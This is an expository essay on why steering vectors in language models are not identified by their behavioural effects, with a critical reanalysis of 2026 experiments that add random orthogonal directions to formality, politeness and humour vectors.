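# Non-identifiability of steering vectors: why edits with the same behavioural effect can have different side effects

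## What a steering vector is and what it would mean to identify one

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while the model is running, to change how it behaves. The model's weights, which it learned in training, stay the same. Different vectors can make the model answer more formally, agree with its user more readily, or refuse fewer requests. Steering takes little compute because it needs no retraining. Some people use it to change a model's behaviour, and others use it to study how the model works inside. To those studying the model, a vector that makes answers more formal looks like evidence of how the model represents formality.

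Both groups face the same difficulty. Very different vectors can produce the same measured change in behaviour, so we cannot tell from the change which vector produced it. Statisticians would say that the behaviour does not identify the vector. Vectors with the same effect on the targeted behaviour can also have different effects on other behaviours. For example, one may leave the model's arithmetic intact while another damages it. How much these other effects can differ depends on what "the same change" means, and that phrase has at least three possible meanings.

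### The residual stream and the edit

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with a shared channel running through them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this channel the residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes its input from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and the earlier layers' outputs.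 After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into logits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, the vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Below, "activations" means the values in the stream at a given layer.

Since the layers communicate by addition, an outsider can add something too. Steering does this at a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + steering strength × steering vector

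In symbols, h′ = h + αv. Later layers process the altered stream exactly as if an earlier layer had produced it. A strength α of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α shifts the stream in the opposite direction.

The strength has no natural unit. Doubling the vector and halving the strength gives the same edit, and the typical size of the residual stream varies by layer and model. A strength of 2 can therefore mean very different amounts of steering in different papers. For this reason, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of the trade-off between steering and capability, reports each strength relative to the typical size of the stream at the edited layer.

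### Where the vector comes from

To make a steering vector for formality, for example, a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ in register and in as little else as possible. One prompt asks for a note to a landlord in formal English, and the other asks for the same note in the style of a text to a friend. The researcher runs the model on all the prompts, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average over the casual prompts from the average over the formal ones. The result is a difference-in-means vector. If each activation had only two numbers, the formal prompts might average (5, 2) and the casual ones (1, 1), which gives the vector (4, 1). Adding that vector at strength 0.5 to an activation of (2, 3) changes it to (4, 3.5).

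Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their formality vector this way from 50 prompt pairs, using activations from the middle layer of each model they studied. Anything the two prompts in a pair share, such as the topic, should cancel in the subtraction, leaving the contribution of formality. But if the formal prompts happen to be longer, the vector will also encode the difference in length.

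A steering vector can be computed from a single pair of prompts or from many. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used one pair, subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Adding the resulting vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the differences over many pairs of multiple-choice questions, identical except for the answer letter at the end. One of the vectors was for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea if the researchers added the vector and gave advice about balanced diets if they subtracted it.

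Difference-in-means is the most widely used method, according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), but two others are also common. One is to pool the activations from formal and casual prompts and find the line along which they vary most, called the first principal component. This line runs from casual to formal if register is the biggest difference among the prompts, but it follows topic if they vary more in topic.

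The other way to find a steering vector is to train it by gradient descent. The researcher freezes the model's weights, measures how far the steered output is from the desired output, and adjusts the vector in many small steps to reduce the difference. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work by Subramani and others in which each vector was trained separately and could make a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence almost exactly.

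These recipes can produce very different vectors. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, constructed a case in which every "positive" activation equals its "negative" partner plus one constant vector. Difference-in-means recovers that vector exactly, while the first principal component of the pooled activations is nearly perpendicular to it. They also compared the methods on a Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to oneself. With the difference-in-means vector, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of about 86%, compared with 79% for a direction from a classifier trained by gradient descent and 64% for the principal component. The choice of recipe can therefore change the behavioural effect, and the claim that different vectors have the same effect needs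 checking case by case.

### Side effects

An edit's target behaviour is the behaviour it is meant to change. Any change it causes in other behaviour is a side effect, sometimes called collateral damage. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on the edit's purpose. For example, a drop in refusals is a side effect if the edit was meant only to shorten answers, but it is the intended change if the edit was meant to correct an over-cautious model.

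Researchers most readily check whether steering reduces a model's accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues tested their steered models on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and found little change. Steering can also make text less fluent. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an older open model, away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of how unnatural the text looks rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were much smaller on Llama 3. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of steering strengths they used because larger ones degraded the text.

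Steering can also change refusals and other traits. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, cite earlier findings that a model steered to be concise also seems less expert, and that steering towards harmless-looking compliance or a particular output style can weaken refusals of dangerous requests. They tested every vector on six kinds of prompt, from coding problems to angry customers, because a side effect can only show up where the affected behaviour has an opportunity to appear. For example, a vector that weakens refusals will look harmless if none of the test prompts call for a refusal.

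### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable when the allowed observations fix it uniquely. Suppose we know only that two numbers sum to ten. They could be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or −2 and 12, so the sum alone does not identify the pair, however carefully we check it. If we also learn that the first number exceeds the second by 4, the pair must be 7 and 3.

The three pairs above have the same sum, but their products are 21, 25 and −24, so someone who has measured only the sum knows very little about the product. In steering, the vector corresponds to the pair, the score on the target behaviour to the sum, and the side effects to the product.

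Venkatesh and Kurapath formally define a steering vector as identifiable if no other vector, up to scale, produces the same distribution of observable outputs across all prompts and steering strengths. The definition ignores scale because doubling a vector is the same as doubling the steering strength. Their argument that steering vectors fail this standard relies on the null space, the set of directions in which a small push has no first-order effect on the logits.

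A recipe with a single answer doesn't remove the problem, because the answer depends on the criterion and prompts that the researcher chose. Im and Li proved that the difference-in-means vector gives a smaller average squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners than any other vector, but a different criterion or different prompts would give a different vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors with seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, and no type clearly steered better than the rest.

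### Three meanings of "the same effect"

In the strictest sense, two edits have the same effect if they give identical logits on every possible prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath's formal definition of equivalence uses this sense and also requires the match to hold at every strength. Two such edits cannot have different side effects in the outputs. Identical logits mean identical probabilities for the next token. Each new token becomes part of the text for the following step, where the logits are identical again, so every possible continuation has the same probability under both edits. Accuracy, fluency and refusal rates all depend on those continuations. If one edit lowers arithmetic accuracy by three points, the other does too. The activations can still differ, and must differ at the edited layer, but the outputs alone cannot reveal this difference.

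In a weaker sense, two edits have the same behavioural effect if they give the same distribution of outputs on the tested prompts. If those prompts are a hundred requests for letters and emails, the edits can't have different side effects on them, but their side effects might still differ when a user asks for help with a crashing program or the dose of a medicine.

The weakest sense of "the same behavioural effect", and the common one in experiments, is the same average score on the tested prompts. Two edits can match on this average and still differ on individual test prompts. If the unsteered model scores 0.4 for formality on every prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, an edit that raises every answer to 0.7 has the same average as one that raises half the answers to 1.0 and leaves the rest at 0.4. Braun and colleagues found that all seven of their prompt types had a positive effect on average,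 but that the effect varied widely between individual samples and often ran opposite to the intended direction. A formality score also measures only formality, so a formal letter with the right date and an equally formal one with the wrong date get the same mark.

Venkatesh and Kurapath use the strictest sense in their definition but the weakest in their main tests, which compare average classifier scores. They measure the difference with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and treat a value below 0.2, conventionally "negligible", as equivalence. Their logit measurements show how far the two senses can differ. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, steering with the formality vector moved the next-token logits by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to that edit moved them by a further 40.9. The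 two edits are therefore not the same in the strict sense, even if a formality classifier gives their outputs the same score.

For this reason, "behaviourally equivalent" is only informative together with a stated test: this score, on these prompts, at this strength.

### What is at stake

Non-identifiability bears on two separate questions. The first is what a successful edit shows about the model. A researcher who adds a vector and sees formality rise might conclude that the vector is the model's own direction for formality. The rise shows that the edit works, but if a vector pointing in a different direction works equally well, the conclusion about the model needs other support. Venkatesh and Kurapath's result concerns this first question. They accept that steering changes behaviour as intended, and describe the limitation as "representational, not functional".

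The other question is which edit to use. A company that wants a more polite customer-service model needs to know which edit makes the model polite enough with the least harm to everything else the model does. It doesn't need to know how the model represents politeness.

Which edit is better to use and which one matches the direction that the model itself uses are separate questions. If two edits produce the same outputs on every input, someone who only needs the outputs can use either, but no behavioural test can show which edit, if either, matches the model's own direction. If the edits tie only on an average score, the choice between them may matter a good deal, and a broader test may well show which is safer. That result alone would not show which edit, if either, matches the direction the model uses.

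## Why one behavioural effect fits many vectors

A steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contains 4,096 numbers, and its effects would have to determine all of them for us to identify the vector. They may not, either because the model doesn't respond at all to some directions or because it responds in ways that the test doesn't record. Venkatesh and Kurapath's main theorem relies on directions that the model doesn't respond to. Side effects come from directions where the response goes unrecorded, and showing that these exist takes much weaker assumptions.

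### The null-space argument

Take a single prompt and a single layer. Everything above that layer turns the activation h into logits, so we can write the logits as F(h). Steering changes them to F(h + αv). The function F contains attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps, which makes its exact behaviour complicated. For small pushes, calculus gives a linear approximation:

change in logits ≈ α J v

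J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that activation number changes.

Suppose that some direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Such directions make up the null space of J, and for any of them

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

In the linear approximation, v, v + v₀, v + 2v₀ and v − 7v₀ all change the logits by the same amount. A single null direction therefore gives infinitely many vectors with the same first-order effect, and none of them is a rescaled copy of v unless v lies along v₀. Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate this with an activation of three numbers and two outputs that depend only on the first two. In that setup, the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 7) have the same effect.

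Their Proposition 1 states that, in real language models, any steering vector is observationally equivalent to infinitely many others that are not multiples of it. It assumes that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the trait, and that J has a rank of at least one. The rank is the number of independent directions to which the logits respond, so the last assumption just means that steering can change the logits.

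If the activation has d numbers, the null space has d − rank dimensions. None of the three assumptions rules out a rank of d, which would leave only the zero vector in the null space, and adding that to v doesn't change v. The proof therefore also needs the rank to be less than d, and an appendix to the paper acknowledges that the argument works whenever the null space has at least one dimension. Whether the rank is less than d depends on the model.

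### Weakly read directions

The shape of J gives no reason to expect a null space. In the typical case Venkatesh and Kurapath describe, the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and an activation has about 4,000 numbers. J therefore gives about 50,000 equations that v₀ has to satisfy, one per row, and v₀ = 0 is the only solution if just 4,000 of them are independent.

They nevertheless expect the rank to be far below 4,000, because a model's outputs and internal representations tend to occupy few dimensions. But that reason concerns where activations normally lie, while the rank of J depends on how the later layers respond to a push, including one to where activations don't normally go. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved with a two-dimensional example that the directions in which activations vary need not match those to which the later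 layers respond. The one direction to which their averaged Jacobian responds can account for almost none of the variation in activations, or almost all of it, without any change to the Jacobians.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, directly computed how a small push to each layer's input changes its output. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. A layer stretches a push in some directions and shrinks it in others, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest scaling factor to the smallest. In Llama, it was typically between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19 and reached 100,000 to a million in the earliest and latest layers.

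These ratios are large but finite, so no layer or chain of such layers reduces any direction to exactly zero. A push in any direction in the middle of the model still has some effect on the stream at the top.

That effect may be very faint. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the matrices for all 32 layers together, a few directions dominated the result. They measured this by the effective rank, the exponential of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the square of one stretching factor divided by the sum of all the squares. If n directions have equal factors and the rest have factors of zero, the effective rank is n. It was 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. In OLMo, an open model with published training checkpoints, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 near the end, so the model learns most of this narrowing. *Equivalent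 Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same steady loss of dimensions through the layers, using a different calculation. This calculation freezes each nonlinear step at its value for a given input, which makes the model an exactly linear map.

When the effective rank is 7, the other 4,089 directions can still have an effect. For example, a matrix with stretching factors of 10, 1 and 0.1 has an effective rank of about 1.06, but a push along any of its three directions still changes the output. A push of length 10 along the middle direction has as large an effect as a push of length 1 along the strongest.

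The figure of 6.7 probably also overstates the narrowing for most steering, because researchers usually steer at a middle layer and so skip the early layers, where the loss is steepest. The measurement is itself limited because Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token at a time, without the surrounding text, and kept only the 512 strongest directions when they multiplied Llama's matrices.

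The null-space argument still holds approximately. If J stretches v₀ by a factor σ, adding v₀ at strength α moves the logits by α × σ × (length of v₀), to first order. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest treating a direction as null if its σ is below, say, one ten-thousandth of the largest. An edit of ordinary size in such a direction would hardly change the logits on that prompt. If σ is only a hundred times smaller than the largest, whether the change is negligible depends a good deal on the size of the edit.

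### The same direction on every prompt

J also changes with the prompt, because the later layers respond differently to different text. For v and v + v₀ to have the same effect on every prompt, v₀ must leave the logits unchanged on all of them. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the logits depend only on the first number for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt then has a null direction, but no direction is null for both.

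Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that collecting more data doesn't help. They stack the Jacobians of all the prompts into one tall matrix, whose null space is the overlap of the separate null spaces. If all the prompts share the same null space, stacking doesn't shrink it. In their illustration, every prompt measures the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions, so the other 896 remain unmeasured.

The argument depends on different prompts leaving the same dimensions unread. If the unread dimensions were unrelated across prompts, two prompts that each left 896 unread would almost certainly have none in common, since 896 + 896 is well below 4,096. Even if each prompt read only 205 dimensions, twenty prompts with unrelated sets would together cover all 4,096.

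Real prompts presumably fall between these extremes. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four models, from the middle layer to the last, on 96 texts that included recipes, contract clauses, SQL queries and Wikipedia articles in six languages. The average Jacobian differed from the individual ones in both its stretching factors and its main directions, so the Jacobian does depend on the prompt. But the comparison covered only the 100 strongest directions of each matrix, and the null-space argument is about the weakest.

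In Llama and most other current models, the direction of the final activation is a practically exact null direction on each prompt. These models rescale the final activation to a standard size before they compute the logits, so a push that only lengthens it makes practically no difference. But the final activation is different for every prompt, so a fixed steering vector that is inert in this way on one prompt will not stay inert across prompts.

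### Finite strengths

The linear approximation holds for small pushes, but steering uses pushes large enough to change what the model writes, which Venkatesh and Kurapath list as a limitation. Their definition of equivalence also requires two vectors to produce identical outputs at every steering strength, which a linear approximation cannot establish.

Adding v₀ can affect later layers through rescaling, even if all their weight matrices map v₀ to zero. The model rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the length of the whole vector. Suppose the activation has length 10 and v₀ is perpendicular to it. Adding v₀ with length 1 increases the total length to 10.05, so rescaling shrinks the original activation by about 0.5%. If v₀ has length 10, the total length becomes 14.1 and the original activation shrinks by 29%. The first-order effect of v₀ is zero in both cases,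 but the larger push weakens everything else the activation encodes.

Steering with v and with v + v₀ would be exactly equivalent if, for every prompt and strength α, v₀ stayed in the null space of J at every point between h + αv and h + α(v + v₀). This is a much stronger condition than Jv₀ = 0 at the unsteered activation h.

### The argument from changed weights

Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a second argument that doesn't use the linear approximation. Suppose the next layer has weights (2, 1), so it computes 2a + b from an activation (a, b). The steering vector (1, 0) adds 2 to the result. If we swap the two numbers in every activation and change the weights to (1, 2), the model's outputs stay the same, but the vector that adds 2 is now (0, 1).

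The same method works with any invertible matrix A. If we replace each activation h with Ah, the weights W with WA⁻¹, and the steering vector v with Av, the layer gives the same output as before. There are infinitely many such matrices, and so infinitely many vectors Av.

Each of those vectors belongs to a different model, though. Adding (0, 1) to an activation in the original model raises the result by 1, not 2. Someone who steers a frozen model cannot change its weights, so according to the paper, only the null-space argument applies to them. The example shows that the numbers in a steering vector mean nothing apart from the weights applied to them, but it doesn't provide a second vector with the same effect on the same model.

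### One score, one equation

All of these difficulties arise because the strict definition compares complete sets of logits. Experiments usually compare an average score, which far more vectors can match.

Suppose we measure formality by generating many answers to a fixed set of prompts and averaging their scores. The average depends on the steering vector. To first order,

change in average score ≈ α g·v

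where g is the gradient, a list of 4,096 numbers giving the rate at which the average score changes as we push each activation number. The dot product g·v multiplies the matching entries of g and v and adds up the results. If we set the strength to 1 and require the score to change by some amount c, the vector has to satisfy

g·v = c

Fixing the score gives one equation in 4,096 unknowns, which leaves 4,095 dimensions free. We can add any vector perpendicular to g to the steering vector and keep the same score. This is true even if J has no null space. J could respond strongly to every direction on every prompt, and the average would still reduce those responses to a single number.

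Many vectors still produce the same score at large strengths, where the equation above no longer holds exactly. Similarly, the points on a hillside that are exactly 300 metres above sea level form a line, however irregular the hill is, and a walker can follow it without climbing or descending. A position on a map has two coordinates, and fixing the height leaves one dimension to move in. Fixing the score leaves a curved surface of 4,095 dimensions around any vector that achieves it, provided that the score varies smoothly and isn't at a peak or on a flat stretch. Because the surface is curved, we may have to adjust the vector as we move to stay on it.

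Measuring more things removes freedom slowly. If we also required the averages for 50 other behaviours to match, we would have 51 equations and 4,045 free dimensions. Scoring 100 prompts separately, instead of averaging them, would give 100 equations and leave 3,996 free dimensions. Matching complete logits is much more demanding because a single prompt supplies about 50,000 equations, although many of them may be nearly redundant. Two different edits can therefore easily have the same formality score, but it is hard to show that they give the same logits.

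The number of free dimensions is a poor guide to how large the side effects can be, which depends on how strongly other behaviours respond to the directions that the target score leaves free. If a few directions dominate the model's response, as Fernando and Guitchounts found, most of the 4,095 free dimensions may hardly matter for a push of moderate length.

### An example with four dimensions

Suppose that an activation has only four numbers. The target behaviour is formality, with gradient g = (2, 1, 0, 0), and the behaviour we want to leave alone is refusing requests, with gradient k = (0, 1, 2, 0). Formality depends on the first two numbers and refusal on the second and third. Neither depends on the fourth. To first order, at strength 1, four different vectors have these effects:

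| Steering vector | Change in formality (g·v) | Change in refusals (k·v) | Cosine similarity to (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0, 0, 5) | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

All four vectors have the same effect on formality, so a researcher who measured only formality would have no reason to prefer one to another. But two of them also change how often the model refuses.

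Those two vectors add refusals in different ways. In (0, 2, 0, 0), the second number produces both the intended formality and the refusals. In (1, 0, 1, 0), the first number produces all the formality and the third only adds refusals, so we could set the third to 0 without losing any formality.

If vectors can be any length, the side effect can be arbitrarily large. For any number t, the vector (1, 0, t, 0) raises formality by 2 and changes refusals by 2t, so the same increase in formality can come with a large rise in refusals, a large fall, or no change. The side effect is fixed only when the other behaviour's gradient is a multiple of g. If k were (4, 2, 0, 0), for example, every vector that raised formality by 2 would raise refusals by 4.

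Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two vectors have the same side effects. The vector (1, 0, 0, 5) is almost at right angles to (1, 0, 0, 0) but has identical effects on both behaviours. The vector (1, 0, 1, 0) is much closer in direction to (1, 0, 0, 0) but has a side effect that (1, 0, 0, 0) lacks. To compare the side effects of two vectors, we need to know how the difference between them affects the model's behaviour.

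### Harmless and risky freedom

We can change the third or fourth number in the example vector without affecting formality. Changing the fourth is harmless because nothing in the model depends on it, so the model behaves the same. Changing the third is risky because it changes refusals, a side effect that the target score doesn't measure.

A risky direction can change the numbers that the target behaviour depends on, as long as the effects on that behaviour cancel. For example, subtracting (1, 0, 0, 0) from (0, 2, 0, 0) gives (−1, 2, 0, 0). The changes to the first and second numbers shift formality by −2 and +2, which cancel, but refusals rise by 2. In a real model, a behaviour may depend on thousands of activation numbers, so many different combinations of changes could cancel in this way.

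Cancellation can also make a direction look harmless when it isn't. The vector (1, −2, 1, 0) has no effect on formality, since 2 − 2 = 0, or on refusals, since −2 + 2 = 0. Adding it to (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2, −2, 1, 0), which still scores 2 on formality and 0 on refusals. But the added vector changes three numbers that the model uses, and a behaviour we haven't measured, such as accuracy in arithmetic, may depend on them in some other proportion. A direction is harmless for every behaviour only if adding it, in the amounts actually used, leaves the outputs unchanged on every prompt.

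Proposition 1 describes directions of that kind. It cannot explain why edits with the same formality score have different side effects, because edits with identical logits have identical side effects. Unexpected refusals come from directions that affect refusals but not formality scores. The one-equation argument shows that such directions exist unless the gradients of formality and refusal happen to be parallel.

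Weakly read directions fall between harmless and risky, because a small edit along one changes little but a large edit may change a lot. The same direction may also have a weak effect on requests for emails and a strong effect on requests for code, so a test that uses only email requests would miss the effect on code.

### How hidden differences come to light

The simplest way to tell two tied edits apart is to test them on new prompts, such as ones that give the model a reason to refuse. A new prompt has a different Jacobian J, and the difference between the two vectors may no longer lie in or near its null space.

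A finer measure can distinguish the edits on the original prompts. In a two-dimensional example from Ostrow and colleagues, a push in one direction has the same effect in every context, while a push in the other has an effect of equal size whose sign flips at random between contexts (and alternates between token positions). The second push has an average effect of exactly zero across contexts, although it acts at full strength in each one. If a steering vector had a component like this, scores for individual prompts would reveal it.

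Two edits can also produce the same text from different logits. Suppose the software always picks the token with the highest logit, and the same token leads by 5 under one edit and by 0.5 under the other. The text is the same, and so is any score based on it. But a small change in the wording of the prompt could reverse the narrower lead, and the answers would differ from that point on.

Two edits that raise a behavioural score equally at one strength may also raise it by different amounts at another, so a match at the tested strength is weak evidence about how they compare at other strengths. If one edit raises the score by 2α at strength α and the other by 2α², both raise it by 2 at a strength of 1. But they raise it by 1 and 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, and by 4 and 8 at a strength of 2. Side effects can also grow nonlinearly. A side effect of size 0.1α² is easy to overlook at a strength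 of 1, where it is 0.1, but it reaches 2.5 at a strength of 5.

Differences can also appear when somebody combines the edit with another one. Suppose a second edit sets the second activation number to zero, perhaps to remove an unwanted trait. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) still raises formality by 2, but (0, 2, 0, 0) now does nothing. Or suppose users notice extra refusals only once the change exceeds 3. If the formality edit adds 2 and an edit made for another purpose also adds 2, users would notice neither alone, but together they add 4. With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the formality edit, the total would have stayed at 2.

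## Adding random orthogonal directions: the 2026 experiments and what they show

In theory, a steering vector can vary along thousands of dimensions without changing the formality score it produces. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this in real models by adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector and checking whether the model's answers still showed the target trait to the same degree. By their measure the answers did, and they concluded that the original vector belongs to a large family of equivalent ones.

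The paper first appeared in February 2026. Venkatesh and Kurapath originally called it *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, and they list it as accepted at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A version from April covers more traits, includes more tests and reports different numbers. The February version is still useful because it contains measurements that help to interpret the later ones.

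### The design

The April experiments cover five traits, up from three in the February version (formality, politeness and humour), and use two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts, using the middle-layer activation at the last token of each prompt.

Next, they drew a random vector u and removed the part of it that lies along v:

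v⊥ = u − (u·v / |v|²) v

Here |v| is the length of v. For example, if v is (2, 0) and u is (3, 4), the formula removes (3, 0) from u and leaves (0, 4), which is perpendicular to v. When the vectors have 4,096 numbers instead of two, this step barely changes u. The cosine similarity between v and a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the random vector is already nearly perpendicular to v, and an "orthogonal direction" in these experiments is in practice a random direction.

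The model then answered 100 new prompts under each of two edits, v and v + v⊥, both at strength 1. In the February version, it gave ten answers per prompt. Each answer received a score between 0 and 1 for the trait. The February version used simple scoring rules based on formal and informal words, sentence length and similar features, while the April version uses classifiers.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the two sets of scores with Cohen's d and took a value below 0.2 as evidence of equivalence. The February protocol had a second criterion, a high correlation between the two sets. If the edits are equivalent, a prompt that gets an especially formal answer under one should tend to get an especially formal answer under the other.

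### The scores

In the April version, the mean d was 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other, both under the paper's threshold of 0.2. But three tables in that version contain individual values above 0.2, so some comparisons fail the paper's criterion. The version also includes a run with 50 random directions, a comparison at several steering strengths, and a comparison with vectors from principal component analysis.

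The February results with ten random directions per trait were similar. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are from Venkatesh and Kurapath, and the last is a separate calculation of the d expected by chance alone.

| Model and trait | Mean d | Correlation | Score with v⊥ alone, as % of score with v | d expected by chance (not from the paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.29 | 100.4 | 0.10 |
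| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.41 | 100.6 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.04 | 100.5 | 0.11 |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.19 | 96.8 | 0.10 |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.35 | 100.4 | 0.09 |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.02 | 95.9 | 0.11 |

Chance alone will usually give two sets of 100 scores different means, even if the same edit produced both. In that case, the standard error of d is about √(2/100), or 0.14, and the average absolute value of d is about 0.11. Using the same prompts for both edits multiplies both figures by √(1 − correlation), which lowers them slightly. The calculation assumes one score per prompt, averaged over the ten answers.

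The reported values and the April means are about as large as we would expect if the two edits were the same. The April version gives the number of test prompts as 100 in one place and 50 in an appendix. The value expected by chance is 0.11 for 100 prompts and 0.16 for 50.

The main test found no sign that the random addition changed the average score, but the correlations were low, and two were practically zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the near-zero correlations to a ceiling effect, where most answers already score close to the maximum, leaving little variation between prompts to correlate. That is plausible, but it raises a problem for the main result, because any two edits will appear equivalent if nearly every answer scores close to the maximum.

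### Whether the steering vector changed the score

A tie between two edits is informative only if at least one of them changes the model's behaviour. We could check this by comparing each edit with the unsteered model, but the February table doesn't include the unsteered score.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random direction v⊥ alone, without v, the model scored between 95.6% and 101.5% of what it scored with v, across the runs with five and ten random directions. They interpret this to mean that a random direction is nearly as effective as the extracted vector, and the original abstract claims "95–100% of the original steering efficacy".

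However, a ratio of scores doesn't measure efficacy. Suppose the unsteered model scores 0.88 for formality, v raises the score to 0.90, and the random direction leaves it at 0.88. The random direction's score is then 98% of v's, even though that direction didn't raise the score.

There is also reason to doubt that random directions could make a model more formal on average, because a random draw is as likely to produce a given direction as its opposite. To first order, opposite directions change formality by equal and opposite amounts, so the average effect is zero. A strong random edit could still raise formality consistently, perhaps by making slang less likely. But the simpler explanation for the ratios near 100% is that neither v nor the random direction changed the score much. On this reading, v raised Llama's formality score by about 3% and had no measurable effect on Qwen's.

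The test at several strengths could have shown whether steering raised the formality scores. In the February version, Venkatesh and Kurapath plotted the scores for v and v + v⊥ at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, so the plot includes the missing baseline at strength 0. But in the text they give only the gap between the two curves, which stayed below 0.022 for Qwen and 0.023 for Llama, and not how far either curve rose. They describe these gaps as under 2.5% of the score, which suggests that the scores were around 0.9 out of 1 and had little room to rise.

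Cohen's d cannot replace the missing baseline, because it compares the difference between two edits with the spread of the scores, not with the effect of steering. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, a d of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of 0.02. That difference is trivial if v raises the score by 0.3, but as large as the whole effect if v raises it by 0.02.

Difference-in-means vectors can change a model's behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used them to visibly change Llama 2's answers, and Im and Li measured large changes in the probability of corrigible answers. The doubt is about these particular vectors, applied at these strengths and measured with these scores.

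### The size of the addition

In the main test, v⊥ has a length of 1. How much adding it changes the direction of v depends on the length of v, which Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report. If v also has a length of 1, the addition turns it by 45 degrees, so the two edits point in clearly different directions. The angle is 11 degrees if v has a length of 5, and less than 3 degrees if v has a length of 20. At a length of 20, the two edits have a cosine similarity of 0.999, so we would expect them to give similar scores.

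The February protocol suggests that the change to v was small. It calls for scaling v⊥ so that v + v⊥ is about as long as v, but adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length. By Pythagoras' theorem, an addition as long as v increases it by 41%, one half as long by 12%, and one a tenth as long by 0.5%. The protocol has no step for shrinking the combined vector afterwards, so only a small addition can meet the condition.

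The unknown length also affects the results for v⊥ alone. A random vector of length 1 may be too short to visibly change the text. The v⊥ scores would then be essentially those of the unsteered model, which would strengthen the suspicion about v raised in the last paragraphs.

### What a random direction can test

If the vector v steers well and the random addition is as long as v, we should still expect the addition to barely change the average score, whether or not the model has a null space.

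To first order, adding a vector w changes the score by g·w, where g is the gradient of the score. A random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with g, just as it does with v, so adding a random vector changes the score by about 1/64 as much as adding a vector of the same length along g. The steering vector v won't lie exactly along g, but even if its cosine similarity with g is only 0.3, a random vector of the same length changes the score by only about 5% as much as v does.

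This calculation doesn't involve the Jacobian's null space. The random push may move the logits a lot, as long as it doesn't make the text consistently more or less formal. The main test would therefore give much the same result whether every direction in the model affects the logits or many directions have no effect. The result is consistent with the argument that one score gives one equation, but it doesn't separately support Proposition 1, which concerns directions that don't change the logits.

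An appendix to an earlier version of the paper offers a similar explanation. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 20–25% of a random perturbation, measured by squared length, lies in the null space. The rest can affect the outputs, but they argue that its effects are incoherent and largely cancel out. If they are right, the addition does affect the outputs, but the scores match because those effects don't add up to a change in formality.

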